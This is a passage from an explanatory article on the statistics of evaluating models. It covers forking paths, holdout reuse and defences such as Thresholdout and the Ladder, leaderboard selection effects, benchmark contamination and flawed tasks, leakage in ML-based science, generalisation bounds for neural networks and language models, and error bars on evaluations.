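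Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can create a multiple-comparisons problem even without fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best. Researchers who are told they have this problem usually reply that they made only one comparison. Gelman and Loken believe them, but say this is no defence unless they chose that comparison in advance. The tests they would have run on other data matter because a p-value depends on what would happen in imaginary repeats of the study, and nobody can work that out without knowing what the researcher would have done in each one.

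One of Gelman and Loken's examples is Daryl Bem's 2011 claim to have found extrasensory perception in college students. In the first experiment, 100 students guessed the future position of erotic pictures better than chance, but not that of other pictures. Bem and two co-authors later replied that earlier research had led them to this exact hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept that earlier research motivated it, but point out that unusually *bad* guesses about erotic pictures would also have fitted the theory, since arousal could interfere with the supposed ability.

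Forking paths are most harmful when effects are small and the data are scarce and noisy. In the example of the two sexes, more data shrinks the spurious gap in proportion to 1/√n, but the false positive rate stays at 9.75%. In a large dataset, the size of the effect is again a safer guide than the p-value. Gelman notes in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that choices made before the analysis, such as which records to exclude, also create forks.

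### The best of several equal models

Engineers face the same problem when they choose a model by its score. They usually fit models to a *training set* and score them on separate data, called a *test set* or *holdout*. Suppose k models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make mistakes independently. Each score on n test cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). On average, the best score is too high by that standard error times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. This expected maximum is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

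| Models compared | Excess with 1,000 test cases (points) | With 10,000 | With 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The winner is no better than the others, so its accuracy on new cases will fall back to about 80%. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the excess smaller. If the scores of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.75, every figure in the table halves.

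With a million test cases the excess hardly matters, even for 10,000 models. But the table covers only the case where the engineers built all the models before they saw any scores.

### How a test set wears out

A holdout gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance because the model does not depend on the holdout data. That independence ends once an analyst uses holdout results to decide what to try next, a practice statisticians call *adaptive data analysis*.

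*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which choosing attributes after seeing the data greatly inflated a model's accuracy score. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a yes/no label set by a coin flip. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if it correlated with the label in the same direction, and by at least one standard error, in both sets. The analyst then predicted the label by adding up the 500 strongest attributes, each with the sign of its correlation. No method can predict more than 50% of coin flips correctly in the long run, but this one scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set, even though a score on 10,000 fresh records would have a standard error of only half a percentage point.

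A short calculation gives the same figure. By luck alone, an attribute that passes the holdout check leans towards the right answer in the holdout data by about 1.5/√n standard deviations, or 0.015. Adding up 500 of them gives a lean of about 7.6, against a random scatter of √500, or 22. The sum leans the right way by 0.34 standard deviations, which makes it correct 63% of the time. For k attributes, the sum's lean is about 1.5 × √(k/n) standard deviations, so it grows with √k, while the advantage from picking the single best of k models grows only with about √(ln k).

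*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how the same idea could be used to cheat in prediction contests. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, scores submissions on a public part of the test set while a contest runs and on a private part at the end. A cheat could make many random submissions, keep those that score at least 50%, and then submit their majority vote on each answer. With 4,000 yes/no answers in the public part, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 52.6%. The majority vote of the better half would score about 61% on the public part but about 50% on the private part.

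### Rationing the test set

Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*. The analyst never sees the holdout and can only send queries to a program called Thresholdout. Each query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a model gets a case right. The program works like this:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiments) plus some random noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
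3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus fresh noise, and take one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, meaning that changing any one holdout record barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual records and cannot fit a model to their quirks. On the pure-noise data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy estimate. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

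If the holdout is a large enough random sample, then with high probability every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting to the training set grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a drawback and offers an alternative.

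The theorem's constants are a bigger obstacle in practice. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a holdout of about 70 million records. If the analyst fixed the 1,000 queries in advance, a standard bound would require about 2,100 records. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulations did well with 10,000 records and looser settings, but the theorem does not cover those settings.

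Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler rule for leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant's score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions they make, so they can learn little about the hidden answers. For k submissions scored on n hidden answers, the worst-case error of the leading score grows roughly as the cube root of ln(k)/n, compared with √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard.

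This guarantee is loose too. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 answers, the best choice of margin guarantees only that the leading score is within about 22 points of the truth. With a million answers, the guarantee tightens to 4 points. When Blum and Hardt tried their attack on the Ladder, it showed only a small bias, far below what the guarantee allows. The Ladder works less well if people open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

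### How real test sets have held up

Real test sets have stayed much more reliable than the attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference could have been due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's rule with the Ladder hardly changed the rankings. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

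For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose original test sets are among the most heavily reused in machine learning. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet one, but their ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

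The newer, more accurate models lost less accuracy than the older ones, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if years of reuse had caused the drop, since the designers of the newest models had seen the most scores. A likelier explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, even though the researchers had tried to match the old ones. The old test sets were therefore good for comparing models but poor for estimating their accuracy on new images.

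Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test set does so little harm partly because an engineer who looks at the score only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Few people submit random answers and combine the ones that happen to score well.

These studies predate modern language models, which are trained on much of the public web, so their training data may include the test questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, ran a similar check by writing roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the drop was small for many of the most capable ones.

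### Choosing what to submit

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. Some were probably better than others, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. The part due to luck would disappear if the ranking used only votes cast after the company had chosen a version. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

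New votes would not remove a model's adaptation to the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The increase could reflect real improvement at answering such questions, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model improved at other tasks. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its model too rarely.

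### Test questions in the training data

Engineers call a benchmark *contaminated* when a model has trained on its test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 programming tasks taken from public code projects. In each, a model must fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

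OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points that added to their scores.

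The tests were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the audit focused on tasks that a model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had once estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

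If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain more from having memorized the hidden requirements than from programming better. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers counted 249.

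This time the main problem was broken tasks rather than contamination. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The standard error for 731 tasks at the best model's score is only about 1.5 points, but it doesn't include the error that broken tasks introduce.

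Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that people should not trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful because it would show whether the models' ranking depends on the faulty tasks.

### Leakage in scientific research

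Contamination is one kind of *data leakage*, in which a model has access during training to information that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They sort the errors into three groups:

- The researcher does not properly separate the training and test data. For example, the same record appears in both, or the researcher uses all the data to choose which inputs to keep.
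- The model uses an input that gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the scientific claim is about. A study may claim to work on new patients but test the model on other images of the same patients.

Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These are some of the reviews on it:

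| Field (year of review) | Papers checked | Papers with errors | Errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (2023) | 171 | 156 | Inputs that give away the answer |
| Radiology (2022) | 50 | 39 | No separate test set |
| Molecular biology (2012) | 59 | 42 | Related cases in both sets |
| Clinical epidemiology (2019) | 71 | 48 | Inputs chosen using the test set |
| Neuropsychiatry (2020) | 100 | 53 | No separate test set |
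| Software engineering (2018) | 58 | 11 | Training on data from after the test period |
| Neuroimaging (2021) | 122 | 18 | Related cases in both sets |

Twenty of the reviews list how many papers they checked, and they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This rate can't be applied to science as a whole, because people tend to review fields where they suspect trouble, and more than a quarter of the 560 papers are in law. The total of 648 is also surely too low. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 "a vast underestimate".

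Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of them claimed a large advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old method, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

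More data does not reduce leakage. Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right, but a tenth of the test cases are copies of training cases that it has memorised. It will score 73% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 70%), whether the test set has a thousand cases or a billion.

Kaggle contests produce more reliable results than published research because the organiser prepares the data and keeps the test answers secret. Most scientists have all the data, including the test answers, while they build their models, and nobody else checks how they split the data into training and test sets.

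### Preregistration, fresh data and perturbed data

In *preregistration*, a researcher publishes the planned analysis, including rules for excluding records and defining groups, before seeing the data. The data then can't influence these choices, so an ordinary p-value regains its intended meaning. Preregistration also prevents the researcher from acting on anything unexpected in the data. Gelman does not consider a single preregistered comparison the best solution, and he and Loken say they often thought of important interactions in their own work only after looking at the data.

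With a large dataset, a researcher can explore one half freely, write down a hypothesis, and test it once on the other half. This makes the standard error √2 times as large as it would be with all the data, which hardly matters with a million records. A million records could instead be split into 100 test sets of 10,000 cases, each with a margin of error of about one percentage point for a yes/no question. Using a new test set for each round of decisions avoids the worst consequences of reuse without any special algorithm.

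Held-back records protect against errors from choosing an analysis or model after seeing the data, but they share any bias in how the dataset was produced. To check for that bias, researchers need data from another source, such as a different hospital. Benchmark builders need questions that have never been on the web. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, although this costs much more than collecting tasks from public code.

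Kapoor and Narayanan propose a *model info sheet* to address leakage, in which researchers answer 21 questions to justify the validity of their test. Readers can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. Peer review alone is not enough to catch leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

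Researchers can also test whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the data or the analysis. One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of whether the relationship between men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth depends on their social class. In the American sample, the result was not significant on the scale used for the Danish sample, but became significant after the researchers dropped two unreliable questions. They may have had good reasons to drop them, but a result that depends on this choice is fragile.

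The *bootstrap* is a common way to perturb the data. It draws new datasets of the same size from the existing records, with replacement, and repeats the analysis on each. Suppose two models' success rates differ by one percentage point on 500 tasks, and on 10% of the tasks one model succeeds and the other fails. The lower-ranked model would score higher in about a quarter of the resampled benchmarks.

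The bootstrap has to repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of inputs. Dwork and colleagues point out that in their simulation, using the bootstrap or *cross-validation* (rotating which part of the data serves as the test set) only to check the correlations would not have prevented the false 63%. The analyst would still have used the same records to choose the attributes and to score the final model.

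## Error bounds on performance with new cases

A model usually scores better on the records an analyst fitted it to than on new ones. Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on that difference, using only the number of records and a measure of how many different models the analyst could have fitted.

A model's *training error* is the share of its training cases that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it gets a new case from the same source wrong. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. For example, a lookup table that stores the answer to every yes/no question in its training data and flips a coin for any other question has a training error of zero. If new questions never repeat old ones, its true error is 50%, so its generalisation gap is 50 percentage points.

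The basic theorems assume that cases are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. Their bounds may not hold if the source changes later.

### One finished model, fresh test cases

Suppose an analyst finishes a model and only then draws n test cases. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved that the probability of the measured error differing from the true error by more than ε is at most

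2e^(−2nε²)

For the proof, let D be the number of errors on the test cases minus its expected value, and let s be any positive number.

1. D reaches nε exactly when e^(sD) reaches e^(snε). A positive quantity reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so the probability is at most the average of e^(sD) divided by e^(snε).
2. The cases are independent, so the average of e^(sD) is a product of n averages, one per case. Each is at most e^(s²/8), because a single case contributes either 0 or 1 error.
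3. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Choosing s = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the total.

Setting the result equal to δ, the chance of failure that the analyst will accept, gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound gives ε = 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. The usual bell-curve margin is 1.0 points for an accuracy near 50% and 0.4 points for one near 95%. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for every sample size and every true error. Neither formula includes the size of the model, so a network with a trillion parameters needs no more test cases than a one-line rule, provided the cases are new.

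### Choosing the model on the same data

Now suppose the analyst uses the n cases to choose among M models. The guarantee has to hold for whichever one wins, so it has to hold for all of them at once. As in the Bonferroni correction, allowing each model a failure chance of δ/M keeps the total chance of failure at no more than δ, a step called the *union bound*. Counting only errors that flatter the model, the result is

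gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, the bound is 2.2 points. If all 1,000 models had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score would be about 1.3 points too high on average, so the bound is reasonably close.

A computer can store 2^b different models in b bits, so ln M is at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b. This count includes every model that any training method could produce in that format, so the bound holds however the analyst searches, even if they look at the data repeatedly. But b can be very large: a billion 16-bit parameters take 16 billion bits. With a billion independent examples, the bound on the gap is then about 2.4, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a trillion examples, it is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Getting the bound down to 5 points takes about 140 examples per bit.

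The *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in running text are not independent examples, so even the trillions that developers use to train language models may not be enough. After "the United States of", the next token is almost certain, and a document about tax law stays on that subject throughout. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails, for the same reason that clustered records carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Whole documents are a more plausible independent unit, but a trillion tokens make only a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, which brings the bound back to 2.4.

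### Counting labellings instead of models

The bit count is crude because many parameter settings make the same predictions. It also fails when parameters can take any real value, because M is then infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved both problems by counting the different ways a family of models can label n cases.

The *VC dimension* of a family is the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, it is three. Lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all 16. If the VC dimension is d, then for larger n the family can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n cases. A million points have 2^1,000,000 possible labellings, but lines can produce fewer than 10^18. Up to constants, d × ln(en/d) replaces ln M in the bound, so the gap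 shrinks once n is much larger than d.

This works well for simple families, but neural networks are far too flexible for it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can give any labels to any n cases with k inputs each. The VC dimension of such a network is therefore at least about half its number of parameters, and engineers often use more parameters than they have examples.

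### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that made the problem hard to ignore. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. These are the results without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting:

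| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 51% | 99.3% | 11% |

On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

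A guarantee that depends only on the family of models and the number of cases must also hold for random labels. With random labels, the Inception network had a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, so any valid guarantee of this kind must allow a gap of 90 points. It must therefore allow the same gap for the true labels, where the actual gap was only 14 points. No refinement of the VC dimension can reduce this allowance. *Rademacher complexity*, a related measure, is defined by how well a family can fit coin-flip labels, and the Inception network can fit them almost perfectly.

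Zhang and colleagues found evidence against the traditional reply that training methods constrain the network by penalising large parameters or randomly switching off parts of it. Without such aids, Inception's test accuracy with true labels fell only from 89% to 86%, and it could still memorise random labels with the parameter penalty switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm has no simple class of models and yet generalises well.

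### Double descent

Test error can fall again once a model is flexible enough to fit its training data exactly, which contradicts another textbook idea. In the classical account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as flexibility increases, falling while the model captures more real structure and rising once it starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) extended this curve past the point of exact fit, and the resulting pattern is known as *double descent*.

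Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 cases, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst chooses the smallest coefficients among those that fit best. The prediction error that comes from fitting noise is about 1 times the noise variance with 50 inputs and 10 times with 90. It becomes very large near 100 inputs, where a single set of coefficients fits every case exactly, including all the noise. With more inputs than that, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the smallest set spreads the noise thinly across the inputs. The error therefore falls from about 11 times the noise variance with 110 inputs to 1 with 200 and 0.1 with 1,000. The method can still miss real structure, so the extra inputs help only if they carry useful information.

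Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, finds this kind of small solution for linear models even when no explicit constraint requires it. Performance on new cases then depends on which of the many possible models training tends to produce, and a count of all the possible models doesn't measure this.

### A compressible model counts as a small one

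The most successful repair keeps Hoeffding's inequality but divides the failure chance unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each model h a weight P(h), called a *prior*, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Model h then gets a failure chance of δ × P(h) instead of δ/M, and the union bound gives

gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Setting every weight to 1/M gives the earlier formula. Unequal weights give a better guarantee if training happens to end at a model with a large weight.

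A file format can supply the weights. Suppose every model has a code made of zeros and ones, and no code is the beginning of another. If the code for h has L bits, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior. The bound becomes

gap ≤ √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The chosen model affects the bound only through its compressed length. If a billion-parameter network compresses to 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, a billion independent examples limit the gap between its training error and its error on new cases to 17 percentage points. Without compression the limit is 240 points, which is meaningless because the gap can't exceed 100. The guarantee covers the decompressed network, which may predict slightly worse than the original. The analyst has to choose the compression format before seeing the data, since otherwise they could assign the chosen model a one-bit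 code.

*PAC-Bayes* theory generalises this from one model to a probability distribution over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The analyst ends with a distribution Q, called the *posterior*, and makes each prediction with a model drawn from it. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P), measures how much information it takes to get from the prior to the posterior. Suppose the prior spreads a parameter evenly over some range, and the model works equally well anywhere in one eighth of that range. The parameter then adds ln 8, or three bits, to the divergence, even if the computer stores it in 16 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't restrict how the analyst finds the model.

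These bounds also hold in the random-label experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and that many random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. Even when the images are known, a model must be at least roughly that size to reproduce almost any such set of labels. The formula then gives an upper limit on the error rate that is above 1, which is correctly uninformative. A network that has learned real patterns, such as what a frog looks like, may compress to a much smaller size.

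### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first error bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained a version of OpenAI's 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in a highly compressed form. A random seed reproduced most of the model, so the code had to record only a much smaller set of adjustable numbers.

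The bound guarantees that the model picks the wrong next token at most 96.4% of the time. This is better than random guessing among some 50,000 tokens, which is wrong 99.998% of the time, but it is still a weak guarantee. The compression also damaged the model so much that it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same method gave no guarantee for the ordinary version of GPT-2, which writes reasonable sentences.

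The next step was to use the much larger number of tokens. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, compare the model's loss on each token with its expected loss given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever that text is. The running sums of these differences form a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality bounds them much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent terms. The n in the formula can then be the number of tokens.

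| Model | Tokens | Next-token error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 74.8% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 58.3% |

For Meta's LLaMA 2 models with parameters rounded to two bits each, the formula adds about 6 points to the measured error of the smallest model and 20 points to that of the largest. The largest model has the worst guarantee because of its size, although it predicts text better than the smaller ones.

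These figures apply only to contexts in the training text, with the next token drawn again. They do not cover contexts the model has never seen, which is what most people would mean by new cases. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow many continuations, so memorising the one that occurred would not be enough to predict the redrawn token well. They also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, although that comparison used only the few sizes of GPT-2.

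### Do the bounds improve with scale?

Language models assign probabilities to possible next tokens. Their usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, measured in *nats*. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. Giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens results in a loss of about 11 nats.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. Let C be the compressed size of the model (in bits, times ln 2) divided by the number of training tokens. The old bound grew with √C times the range of the loss. In the new bound, the largest term is C × ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens, and the √C terms have much smaller multipliers. The new bound is much tighter when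 C is well below 1.

In a typical case, with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter (roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget), the gap between loss on new text and training loss is at most about 1.8 nats, compared with a training loss of about 2. The bound therefore allows the typical probability of the correct token to fall from 14% on training text to about 2% on new text. In practice, the gap is extremely small for models that see each text only once or a few times, so the bound is still very loose.

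A better compressor helps. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, store the training process of a "student" model instead of its parameters:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text, using a known random seed.
2. A "teacher" model that has learned from real data selects one batch, by a rule that makes the selected text statistically the same as the teacher's own output.
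3. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only the batch's number.

Anyone with the starting student, the seed and the list of numbers could repeat the training and get the same model. The numbers are short when the student and the teacher nearly agree, however many parameters the student has. This came to about one bit per parameter at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which by the formula above gives a gap of roughly 0.7 nats instead of 1.8. (The guarantee covers the student and not the teacher.)

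Qiu and colleagues also found that the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow, so the bound tightens with scale. If this continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected when a model begins to memorise.

### Whether anyone should use them

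A fresh test set is better for measuring a model's performance than bounds computed from training data. With 10,000 independent documents, it gives the average error per document to within 1.4 points, for new contexts as well as old ones, and needs no compression. The bounds are more valuable as explanations. They show that large networks can generalise because the functions they learn are much simpler than their parameter counts suggest, but not why training finds such functions.

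Even a tight bound would leave out much of what users care about. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the prediction of single tokens in natural text, not the quality of the text a model writes, which may be more relevant.

The approach is more promising when an engineer changes only a small part of a system and has few labelled examples to set aside. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compresses only the change that later training makes to an existing model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to prompts, the instructions given to a model. If an engineer uses 1,000 examples to choose a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, and every prompt has equal weight, the gap can be up to 33 points. If the prior gives more weight to natural wording, so that each token takes 3 nats to encode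 instead of 11, the limit falls to 18 points, which is still wide. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sharper form of the inequality for models that grade other models' answers.

### Error bars on model evaluations

Developers usually report a language model's score on a fixed set of questions, often without a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the ordinary standard error applies, with some adjustments.

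The first adjustment is for related questions, such as several about the same passage or one question in many languages. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared standard errors for real models with and without it. The last column divides the number of questions by the resulting design effect.

| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Adjusted | Equivalent independent questions |
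|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The effect of the adjustment also varies widely in later work. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, the adjustment made the interval for the pooled result 7.6 times as wide. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, it widened the intervals by only 11–27% and left the models' ranking unchanged. When planning an evaluation, it helps to consider how many sources the problems come from as well as how many problems there are, as the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests.

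Language models also answer with some randomness, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. Asking each question several times reduces the variance from this randomness, but not the variance from which questions are in the set. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

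Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always give its most probable answer. In the same example with true/false questions, the variance is then the same as with one random answer per question, and asking each question repeatedly no longer reduces it. The change can also shift the average score.

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst should calculate the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 82% on 2,000 questions, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 1.24 points for the difference, so the 2-point lead is not significant at the 0.05 level. Pairing the scores by question reduces the standard error to 0.88 points, which makes the lead significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package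 for these calculations, warns that a 2-point lead on a few thousand questions is often within the range of random variation.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept the need for error bars but object to using the bell-curve formula for small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was much worse with fewer questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

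They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, whose 95% version is centred on roughly the score the model would have with two extra successes and two extra failures. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The choice of interval hardly matters for a benchmark with thousands of independent questions, but many of the hardest and most expensive benchmarks have fewer than a hundred.

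None of these formulas corrects for the way benchmark authors choose their questions, so an error bar doesn't show how the model would do on the questions its users ask.

### Average accuracy and consistency

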